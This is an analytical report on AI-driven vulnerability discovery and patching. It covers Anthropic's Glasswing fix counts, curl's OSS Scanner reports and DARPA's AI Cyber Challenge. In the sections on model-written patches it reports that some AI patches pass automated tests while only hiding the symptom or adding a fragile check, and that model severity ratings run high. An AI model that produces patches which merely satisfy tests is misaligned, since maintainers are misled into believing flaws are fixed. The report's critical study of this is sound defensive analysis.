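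The gap was already wide in September, when *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reviewed the ledger. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings at that point, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 were marked as fixed. The dashboard showed 421 patches for the same period. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported Garrity's next count, with 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers.

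Those two numbers add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's 5,087 reports. So the two records nearly match on how many flaws Anthropic has reported, but they differ on whether maintainers have fixed 217 of them or 629.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German site that runs its own AI search for flaws, attributes the difference to definitions. On the dashboard, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. The ledger's "fixed" label seems to be narrower, but Anthropic's glossary doesn't define it. Garrity's own research also suggests the ledger count is too low. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 442 entries in the public CVE catalog that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. A catalog entry doesn't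 prove that a patch exists, but maintainers commonly publish the two together. The dashboard's 629 is probably closer to the truth, but even by that count, seven of every eight reported flaws have no known patch.

According to VulnCheck, Anthropic added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes between September and November. The dashboard shows 208 more patches over the same period. Even by that count, maintainers were falling behind, because the number of reported flaws more than doubled while the number of patches rose by half.

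VulnCheck also misreads the increase in duplicates in the ledger, from two in September to more than 1,650 in November, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a finding is labeled a duplicate when it is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Flaws that somebody else already knew about go into a different category, along with other withdrawn entries.

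The correct reading also reflects poorly on Anthropic. In early October the company said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. A month later the dashboard showed only 3,225 direct reports, because Anthropic had found many duplicates and stopped counting them. Maintainers had apparently received well over a thousand redundant reports, and it takes time to recognize each one as a duplicate.

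The September review provides better evidence for VulnCheck's concern about delay. It found 18 flaws that others had discovered and maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. An attacker who found an unreported flaw would have no reason to tell anyone.

### How serious the flaws are

Maintainers need severity ratings to decide what to fix first, but Claude's ratings are too high to help much. Garrity looked at the ledger entries in September that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical and maintainers had rated 51.3% that way, so maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings.

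That is close to the 62.4% that outside reviewers confirmed in May, although the samples differ. The May figure covers only flaws that the model had rated high or critical. The September comparison covers flaws that the model had given any rating, but only those that the maintainer had also rated, usually in a public security notice. The September sample therefore leans toward flaws that maintainers took seriously enough to announce, and agreement on the rest may be worse.

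Garrity suspects the model was given a generic instruction to rate severity, and that an expert's prompt would produce better ratings. Whether a flaw is critical or harmless also often depends on how people use the program, which a model can't easily determine. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally gives the maintainer the final word.

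### Why companies fix their own code faster

A company that searches its own code for flaws can skip some of the slowest stages. It doesn't have to persuade strangers that a flaw is real, and it pays the people who will write the patch. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security scanner, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic knew of only 97 patches by open-source maintainers at about the same time. It attributes the difference mostly to companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic doesn't give the severity of the 2,100 flaws or say how many others the companies found but didn't patch.

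Mozilla's work on Firefox is the best-documented case. In March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025. The 271 flaws Mozilla later fixed with Mythos Preview include every severity, while the 81 from GPT-6 Cyber include only serious ones, so the figures can't be used to judge which model searched better. Mozilla's fixes show that a staffed team can handle hundreds of reports, and Firefox's automatic updates then deliver the patches to most users.

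Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Cloudflare runs much of its software on its own servers, so it can install fixes there as soon as they are ready. But Anthropic's account doesn't include how many of the bugs Cloudflare has fixed.

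Microsoft has many more customers to reach. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the company fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and that it credited language models for the volume. Palo Alto Networks, another Glasswing partner, had already issued a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. Releases this large move the bottleneck to customers, who have to test and install the patches.

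Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026), though "issues" may include much besides exploitable flaws. Outsiders can check few of the figures companies give for their own code, because the flaws that partners find and quietly patch never appear on Anthropic's dashboard, as KIberblick points out.

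Flaws are easiest to fix before anyone depends on the product. HAWK was a method for making digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. PostQuantum.com reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. No product used HAWK, so nobody had to write or install a patch.

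### What curl's maintainers received

Stenberg's team had a very different experience from Mozilla's. According to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, the team spent a few hours reviewing the five findings from Mythos Preview's first scan and confirmed that one was a minor vulnerability. Three others were false alarms about behavior that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was a bug with no effect on security.

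In late October, curl joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Anthropic started the service because it had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate flaws, as its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains. Projects that join get the findings directly, without anyone at Anthropic checking them first, so the maintainers have to check them.

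On November 5 the service sent curl a single email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 rated low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts on the 45:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not even bugs.
- 1 was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the very vulnerability it described.

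Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real problem of some kind, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The 91% is the closer comparison to the "true positive" rate of 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, because that rate includes real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they lie in code that attackers can't normally reach. Anthropic's rate also covers only findings that the outside firms have reviewed. VulnCheck questioned the rate using an earlier, incomplete tally of the 45 findings. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which bugs to call vulnerabilities, and maintainers know more about how people use their software. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". He added that the team had recently raised its own standard for what counts as one.

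Labeling a flaw a vulnerability rather than a bug creates more work. The maintainers have to write a public notice and work out when the flaw first appeared, and everyone who ships curl has to decide whether to act on it. The maintainers can't ignore minor vulnerabilities either, since a reporter can appeal and have someone else add the flaw to the CVE catalog.

Curl had more flaws left than the small yield from Anthropic's scans might suggest. Its maintainers confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 up to mid-November. The security startup AISLE had found 35 over the previous year or so, more than any other group or person in the project's history. Stenberg (2026) has only praise for this work in *A curl audit by Aisle*. Like Anthropic, AISLE used AI to search the code, but skilled people were responsible for its reports, and its employees wrote several dozen of the changes to curl.

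By October, all of curl's main maintainers felt overloaded. The project announced that from October 26 it would handle reports of low or medium severity in public, and only high and critical ones in private. Stenberg (2026) admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the lesser flaws. In return, anyone can help assess a report or improve a patch before release, and companies that ship curl can prepare earlier. This seems reasonable for a project where over 90% of submissions fall below high severity, but it means that, for most flaws, curl has given up the private period that coordinated disclosure depends on.

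### The costs of patching in a hurry

Maintainers with so many reports to handle may be tempted to let a model write the patches too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study for the password company 1Password, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested how well this works. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the settings that verified defenders get, to patch six complex vulnerabilities, including Copy Fail. In some trials the model had one attempt, and in others it could revise its patch after an automated check or explore the code freely. The researchers also varied how accurate and complete the instructions were.

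The researchers counted a patch as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had low success rates. Some patches protected only part of the vulnerable code. Others passed the tests by adding a fragile check but left the underlying cause unfixed. The researchers conclude that highly automated patching is currently more likely to change a program's behavior, hide a flaw or add a new one than to fix a known one. They tested only six flaws, chosen to be hard, and both developers have since released stronger models. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often models fail on simple flaws, but it is a good reason to have an expert review each patch.

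The curl reports also support this. Stenberg says a few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but that more often somebody had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open two weeks after the email arrived.

A bad patch can remove protection without anyone noticing, because the maintainer marks the flaw as fixed and people stop looking at it. Stenberg has noticed that whenever curl announces fixes, some researchers immediately run AI models over them to look for mistakes and for similar flaws nearby.

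Even a correct patch can break the system it is installed on. Several large organizations, including the US National Security Agency, had technology failures between November 11 and 17, 2026. The US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected. The agency's outage shows why a cautious administrator might wait to install a patch, but one official's explanation of one failure doesn't show that hurried patching is a common cause of outages.

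Anthropic advises organizations to shorten the time they spend testing and installing patches. This is probably right for public web servers, since attackers can now build an exploit from a patch within days or hours. A hospital or power company has more to lose from a faulty update, and may do better to install it on a few machines first. In the meantime, all of these organizations can reduce the risk with measures that don't depend on any one patch, such as safer default settings, two-factor authentication and detailed logs.

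### Slower reports and shorter deadlines

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Its policy is now to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings. This gives maintainers more time, but it also leaves confirmed flaws unreported and unfixed for longer, and someone else may find them in the meantime. Reporting the most dangerous flaws first minimizes the harm from this delay, which is another reason severity ratings should be accurate.

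However, Anthropic plans to give maintainers less time once it has reported a flaw. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets out the changes, which apply to reports it sends from January 1, 2027.

| | Current policy | From January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of high and critical flaws | 90 days after the report | 30 days |
| Publication of other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
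| Referral to an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publication of flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic argues that the 90-day period assumed that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw and that people wrote every fix by hand. It says different people are finding the same flaws more often as models improve, so a flaw may not stay secret for three months. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic will agree on a separate schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws in the technical standards that many products share. The new deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner.

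A short deadline works well for a company like Mozilla, which can move people onto the problem. It is much riskier for a volunteer project that is already behind, because the flaw may be published before a patch exists, and attackers would then learn of it while users have no fix. Anthropic has said that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but this is weak evidence that 30 days is enough. The average can include only flaws that maintainers had already patched, which in May were 75 of 530.

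Anthropic is holding some reports of high- and critical-severity flaws that are past even the 90-day limit, and has given those maintainers 30 more days before it publishes. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws have already gone unfixed through a deadline three times as long as the new one.

### Help for maintainers

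The most effective help so far seems to be a checked report with a tested patch. AISLE's work on curl is one example. Another is KIberblick's flaw search, which is far smaller than Anthropic's. KIberblick reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% have been fixed. Its staff confirm each finding and attach a demonstration that the maintainer can repeat. The 80% figure is self-reported, and the projects may have been unusually responsive, but it is far higher than Anthropic's 12%. However, careful checking limits how many flaws a team can report.

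Anthropic includes a candidate patch with its reports when it can, labels it as a candidate, and offers to help finish it. For a small project, that help may be more useful than the draft, since the 1Password tests suggest that a plausible patch from a model can still leave the flaw unfixed.

AI companies are also funding repairs. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security and created the Defender Advantage Fund, which will begin with a few large grants. The grants will support patching known flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways other projects can copy, and redesigning software so that whole classes of attack stop working. The redesigns could save the most labor in the long run, because they would prevent flaws that maintainers would otherwise have to fix one by one. Anthropic also supports two joint repair efforts, Akrites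 and Gold Eagle. In June, OpenAI and its partners announced a similar aim, to "Patch the Planet", as part of Daybreak.

The curl team spent days reading 45 long reports and deciding which ones mattered, and credits don't compensate them for that time. Anthropic's partnership with Alpha-Omega, one of the open-source security programs it funds, is aimed more directly at this problem because it helps maintainers sort and process the reports they receive.

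## Running a public competition for automated defense: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Few people have time to check a flaw, patch it and test the patch before they report it. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, paid teams to build cyber reasoning systems, DARPA's term for programs that find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities without human help. All seven finalists published their systems, so defenders could use them without applying for access.

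### Planted flaws in real software

DARPA (2023) announced the contest at Black Hat, a security conference, in August 2023. The health research agency ARPA-H joined the following March and committed $20 million to prizes and to putting the tools into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from the semifinal in August 2024. Each finalist then received $2 million to improve its system over the next year, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that finished second.

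Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*. They studied the systems' code and the contest's database, and talked to the organizers and the teams. Some of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, and others at Kudu Dynamics, which helped run the contest.

The organizers planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source projects, including curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modeling them on old ones, so that a language model could not recall the fix from its training data. In some challenges a system had to search a whole project, and in others it had to judge whether a proposed change to the code was safe. Eight challenges had no planted flaw, so a system could score on them only by finding a real one.

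The scored round lasted about 143 hours, during which teams could not touch their systems. Each system had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits, and had to manage both budgets itself. Three earlier unscored practice rounds let the teams and the organizers find faults in their own software.

DARPA had held a contest between machines once before, the Cyber Grand Challenge. In its final in August 2016, seven systems spent more than eight hours defending custom-built programs and looking for weaknesses in their opponents' copies, according to DARPA (2016). The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) describes how Mayhem and its rivals worked on compiled programs, without the source code, and relied mainly on fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically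 generated inputs to find ones that crash it. Symbolic execution works out mathematically which inputs would reach a particular part of the program.

The 2025 finalists also had language models that could read source code, and they worked on software in real use. They didn't attack each other and earned no points for developing a flaw into a full exploit. These rules suit a contest meant to help defenders, although attackers also often start from an input that crashes a program.

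### How the scoring worked

A system could submit four things:

| Submission | Maximum points | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 2 | An input that triggers the flaw |
| Patch | 6 | A change that removes the flaw and leaves the program working |
| Assessment | 1 | A judgment on whether an automated flaw report is right |
| Bundle | 7 | A link between the submissions that concern the same flaw |

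A patch earned three times as many points as a proof of a vulnerability because it saves the developer more work. A bundle with any wrong link lost as many points as a correct bundle would have earned, because a misleading report wastes the developer's time.

Proofs, patches and assessments lost value over time, down to half at the deadline:

points = maximum × (0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time))

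Suppose a system has 12 hours to search a project and submits a proof and a patch after three. It gets 87.5% of the maximum points for each, or 1.75 for the proof and 5.25 for the patch. Linking them correctly adds half their sum, 3.5 points, for a total of 10.5. If it submits both after nine hours instead, the total falls to 7.5.

The organizers then multiplied each challenge's score by an accuracy factor, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate:

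accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its score. One that was right 50% of the time lost about 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost about 13%.

These rules rewarded quick, specific patches. A patch had to stop every proof of the flaw from any team or the organizers, so hiding one crash wasn't enough. When several patches covered the same flaws, the organizers credited the smallest set that fixed them all and counted the others as inaccurate. This discouraged submitting many versions of one patch.

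The accuracy rule was more lenient than maintainers would be. A system with nine accurate submissions could add a wild guess and lose only 0.01% of its score for that challenge if the guess was wrong. DARPA wanted to leave room for experiments, but a wrong guess burdens a volunteer who has to read it far more than it hurt the system's score. The rule still affected the prizes. Without its 16-point penalty, Theori would have finished second instead of third and won $1.5 million more.

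### Inside a cyber reasoning system

The finalists' systems differed a good deal, but most followed roughly these steps:

1. Build the project and find its harnesses, which are small programs that feed test inputs to one part of it.
2. Search for an input that triggers a flaw. Fuzzers keep altering existing inputs, while language models read the code and write short scripts that generate promising ones.
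3. Save the input as a proof and discard proofs of flaws the system already knows about.
4. Ask a language model to work out the cause and write a patch.
5. Rebuild the program, run the proof against it again and run the project's own tests. If anything fails, return the result to the model for another attempt.
6. Submit the patch and link it to the proof.

Combining fuzzers with language models helps because each can supply what the other lacks. A fuzzer can make millions of attempts with little computation, but random changes rarely produce a valid spreadsheet file or a correctly compressed block of data. A model can learn the format from the code and write an input that passes the program's format checks. Even if that input doesn't trigger the flaw, it gives the fuzzer a better starting point.

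Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won by combining as many methods as it could, so that if one failed, another might still work. Its system, Atlantis, ran several independent flaw-finders that shared useful inputs. It also had eight patching agents, six built by the team and two ready-made coding agents, and stopped as soon as any of them produced a patch that passed its checks. It used models from four companies and one that the team had trained further itself.

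The fourth-place system, FuzzingBrain, had a much simpler structure. AI wrote more than 90% of its code. It ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel and, for everything else, used 23 strategies for prompting language models, each in its own script with few dependencies. It found several flaws that fuzzing alone missed, which is good evidence that the models contributed. But only 23.3% of its patches were accurate, compared with 83.8% for Atlantis.

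### Reconciling the results

DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, award slides by program manager Carney) and later corrected the number to 63 (*AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, DARPA, 2025). The correction changed the percentages but not what the systems had done.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as first announced | Final, corrected |
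|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, though DARPA's text also describes it as a share of the flaws the teams identified. The teams patched 80% of the flaws they identified.

The totals combine all seven systems, so someone who ran only one of them should expect less. Of the four fractions that determine what a head start achieves, the contest tested only the two for finding and patching. It didn't require a maintainer to accept a patch or a user to install it. The 45 minutes also excludes any time a maintainer would spend reviewing the patch.

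Real flaws give a better idea of how the systems perform outside a contest. DARPA reported 18 real flaws (6 in C and 12 in Java), with patches for 11. All 11 patches were for Java code, according to Carney's slides. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. *Hack to the Future*, by Woeste of OSTIF, a nonprofit that handled the disclosures, reports 27 candidates. OSTIF's contractor reproduced all 27.

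But not all of them mattered. Many of the Java flaws made a program run out of memory or stack space. The Apache POI project, which reads Office documents, tells its users to expect any kind of error when processing a file, so it didn't treat such crashes as security problems. Other projects had already fixed their flaws by the time OSTIF's contractor reproduced them. Woeste suggests that cyber reasoning systems should read a project's documentation before deciding what to report. Doing so might also have reduced the number of bugs in curl that Anthropic's scanner labeled as vulnerabilities.

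### What the $152 covers

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task and compared this with bug bounties, which can run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because a bounty pays for a complete and confirmed flaw, while DARPA counted any successful proof, patch, assessment or bundle as a task. Computing and models for the final cost $359,000 in total, which works out to about 2,360 successes at $152 each, so the average counts the same flaws many times.

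Two other calculations are more useful to a defender. The $359,000 comes to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched, though that includes seven teams duplicating each other's work. Team Atlanta spent $103,300 and correctly paired a proof with a patch 34 times, or about $3,000 per pair, which is still cheap for a proven flaw with a working patch.

These figures exclude the $14 million the finalists received to develop their systems, the $8.5 million in final prizes and the organizers' work preparing the software. Development is a one-time cost, so it adds less to the cost of each repair as people reuse the tools, but the cost of checking patches doesn't fall in the same way.

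### Why reliability decided the ranking

To see how hard the planted flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on them. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The test favored the fuzzer, because the researchers ran it only on harnesses that could reach a flaw, whereas a contest system might have dozens of harnesses to choose from. The organizers had also made some flaws easy to find so that they could test patching.

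The contest systems found 54 flaws, including 22 that the fuzzer had missed. Fuzzing, a much older technique, could therefore have found about 32 of the 54. Of the 22 that it missed, 15 were in challenges that directed the system to a recent change in the code, so language models seem to add most when they check a specific change.

Many systems failed for ordinary engineering reasons. Building Wireshark, which has nearly five million lines of code, produced 47 harnesses of 455 megabytes each, which could fill a system's disk. One flaw crashed the program only on its second run, so systems that ran each proof once discarded valid ones. Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then ran out of resources. 42-b3yond-6ug's system earned the second-highest score for proofs, but a bug in its software stopped most of its patches from reaching the organizers.

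The table combines Carney's scores and accuracy rates with spending figures from Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | Score | Accurate submissions | Spent on computing and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | $57,800 |
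| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | $7,800 |

Trail of Bits's system stopped working after the third of the contest's seven phases, and Theori's stopped after the fourth. Atlantis, the winning system, kept running and built most of its lead after that. It had faults too, and failed on every challenge based on Apache POI. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three. The ranking is therefore poor evidence of which team had the best methods for finding or fixing flaws. Theori, for instance, had the best score for Java proofs and spent less than a third as much as the winner.

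### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave two simpler patching agents the same 63 flaws, along with a proof and a crash report for each. The agents were Claude Code, a general programming tool, and a small agent called MultiRetrieval. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The researchers rebuilt each patched program, ran the proof and the project's tests, and then had two people review every patch that passed.

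The reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that had passed the automated checks (38%) and 26 of the 57 from MultiRetrieval (46%). That left Claude Code with correct patches for 33 of the 63 flaws and MultiRetrieval with correct patches for 31.

Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent might add an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions and leave the faulty logic in place. Others broke something that the tests didn't cover. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. Another caused a memory leak by removing a line that released memory.

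The two agents together used $341 worth of model time, while reviewing their patches by hand took two person-weeks. Review may therefore account for most of the cost of automated patching. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Atlantis's patching agents, the contest's organizers also checked the submitted patches by hand, so the figure of 43 should be more trustworthy than a count of patches that merely passed tests.

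Combining systems reduces the errors but does not remove them. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) describes how a group that included members of Team Atlanta reviewed 630 AI-written patches. Between 20% and 40% were wrong even though they had passed every automated check. Choosing among patches from several systems did at least as well as the best single system.

Newer models have not solved the problem either. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 patching agents, including the contest's top three, on 213 flaws in C and C++ code. It ran many different crashing inputs against each patch and checked whether the patched program behaved like a correctly repaired version on normal inputs. The best three of the 11 agents stopped over 97% of the original crashes but properly fixed only about half of the flaws. Atlantis stopped 92.0% and fixed 48.4%. For 67 of the flaws, no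 agent produced a proper fix, however much it was allowed to spend.

One of their examples, from an older set of test flaws, involves mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler sometimes packed a function's arguments incorrectly, and the program crashed later when another component tried to read them. The agent added a check where the crash happened, which stopped the reported crash but didn't fix the compiler. A similar operation on a different type of data still triggered the flaw, and an attacker who read the patch would learn where to look for it.

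The PatchBench result exaggerates how often patches fail on typical flaws, because the researchers chose flaws whose cause lies away from the crash. Like the smaller 1Password study, it still supports having an expert review each patch. The contest systems also did worse than general-purpose agents running the same model, so much of the patching skill the teams built in 2025 may now come with an ordinary coding tool.

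### From the contest into use

When the winners were announced, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million for using the systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time this phase ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite. The government paid out $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw. That average is about 66 times the $152 per task, but it reflects prize money, not what the work cost.

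*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the published code for all seven systems was still largely unusable outside the original teams more than six months after the final. The teams had built their systems for a cloud environment that the organizers had since shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Four teams had released standalone versions or instructions for running their systems locally, but nobody could easily combine a good fuzzer from one system with a good patcher from another.

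The researchers built OSS-CRS to address this. It gives the systems a common way to exchange proofs and patches, limits what each can spend, and runs on a single computer. It works with any project set up for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service, which covers more than 1,000 open-source projects. When Chin and colleagues moved Atlantis to it, they found 10 new bugs in eight projects, three of them high-severity. OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's open-source security program, took over the framework in April 2026.

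Later results are encouraging, though the numbers are small. Woeste reports that Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, and that maintainers had fixed nine and were working on eight more. FuzzingBrain, the simplest system, found 62 in 26 projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 of those and patched 36, or 58% of the 62, which gives FuzzingBrain the best documented record of repairs since the contest.

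Operators of critical infrastructure have been much slower to take part. Theori, whose researcher found the Copy Fail flaw in Linux, sells a commercial version of its system called Xint. It told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with "fewer than five" infrastructure organizations. A free license doesn't solve any of the problems that held operators back. Some didn't understand how the system would work on their equipment. Others thought their own security staff were sufficient, or wanted the help but couldn't get permission to accept it.

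The best example of adoption so far is Trail of Bits' work with the US health department on medical devices, which the firm says has fixed many vulnerabilities. But the firm had to build an entirely new system, because device software usually comes in compiled form, whereas the contest had supplied source code. Carney hopes that fixes to common open-source components will reach device makers anyway.

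Attackers may not wait for that. In November 2026, the security firm Forescout said its AI tool had taken 90 hours to find 99 vulnerabilities in embedded software common in critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*). Forescout estimated that the work would otherwise have taken nine months.

No government appears to have held a direct successor to the contest. The US Department of Homeland Security opened an AI prize competition in September 2026, but it is for detecting biological threats (Camden, 2026, *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection*). Britain has tried shorter events in which government departments tested frontier models (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*). The US program Gold Eagle coordinates efforts to fix flaws and awards no prizes. Experts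 said the government had promised too much for Gold Eagle, but that the program could help organizations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

### What open tools and restricted models each offer

A maintainer can inspect and change the code of the contest's systems and keep using it for as long as it works. An order like the one that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June would not remove the copies people already have.

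However, an open system still needs a language model, and the finalists relied almost entirely on commercial ones. Only one team used an open-weight model it had fine-tuned. Anyone who connects Atlantis to a commercial model depends on that model's price and safeguards, and a classifier may block a request to write an input that crashes a program. Using an open-weight model avoids this dependence, but the contest gave teams little reason to test how well one works.

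The savings are also less certain than the teams suggest. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which makes a competing tool, told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching its code with Claude and find little of value. Chin and colleagues warn that a single run of a cyber reasoning system can cost more than $1,000 an hour without spending limits. A small project should set a spending limit and start with recent code changes, where the contest's systems did well.

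Restricted models can do more than the contest systems. Mythos Preview could search programs that nobody had prepared for it and build complete attacks, which help a defender judge how dangerous a flaw is. The contest systems worked only on C and Java projects that already had harnesses, and their proofs often showed only that a program could crash. The restricted model is the better choice for an operating system or a browser, whose makers can afford the search and will probably qualify for access.

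Attackers can download the contest's open systems too, so defenders can gain a head start only by using the part that writes and tests patches. The many projects already in OSS-Fuzz could run a system on every proposed change and have a maintainer review its suggestions, which could catch some flaws before they reach users.

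## Giving biodefense groups early or wider access

Biodefense groups try to prevent, detect and respond to dangerous outbreaks, whether they start naturally, in a laboratory accident or in an attack. These groups include public health agencies, vaccine developers, government laboratories and the companies that make DNA to order. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had opened several access programs for life scientists, including some specifically for biodefense. Unlike Mozilla, which published a record of its Firefox repairs, neither company has published a record of what biodefenders achieved with that access.

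A DNA synthesis company could use a head start to improve how it screens orders, so that it doesn't ship the gene for a toxin. A health agency could look for early signs of an outbreak in clinic records or sewage, and forecast how the disease will spread. Researchers could design diagnostic tests, vaccines and treatments. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists these uses, along with protective measures that don't involve drugs, such as masks and ventilation.

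A few months' lead helps most with screening, because a company can update its screening software as quickly as any other program. It helps less with detecting outbreaks, since people still have to collect and test samples, and least with vaccines and treatments, which take longest.

### Why a biological patch takes longer

Models are already good at one early step in making a drug, which is designing proteins that attach to a biological target. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, designed proteins for 12 targets. Two outside organizations tested the designs in the laboratory, and nearly half of the designs attached, compared with 10 to 15% in typical protein design.

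One target was a surface protein of Nipah virus, which kills a large share of the people it infects. Mythos 5.1's designs attached about ten times more tightly than the best competition entries aimed at the same part of the protein. But a competition entry aimed at a different part did about as well as Mythos 5.1's best design, so the model's lead over other designers was smaller than the tenfold figure suggests.

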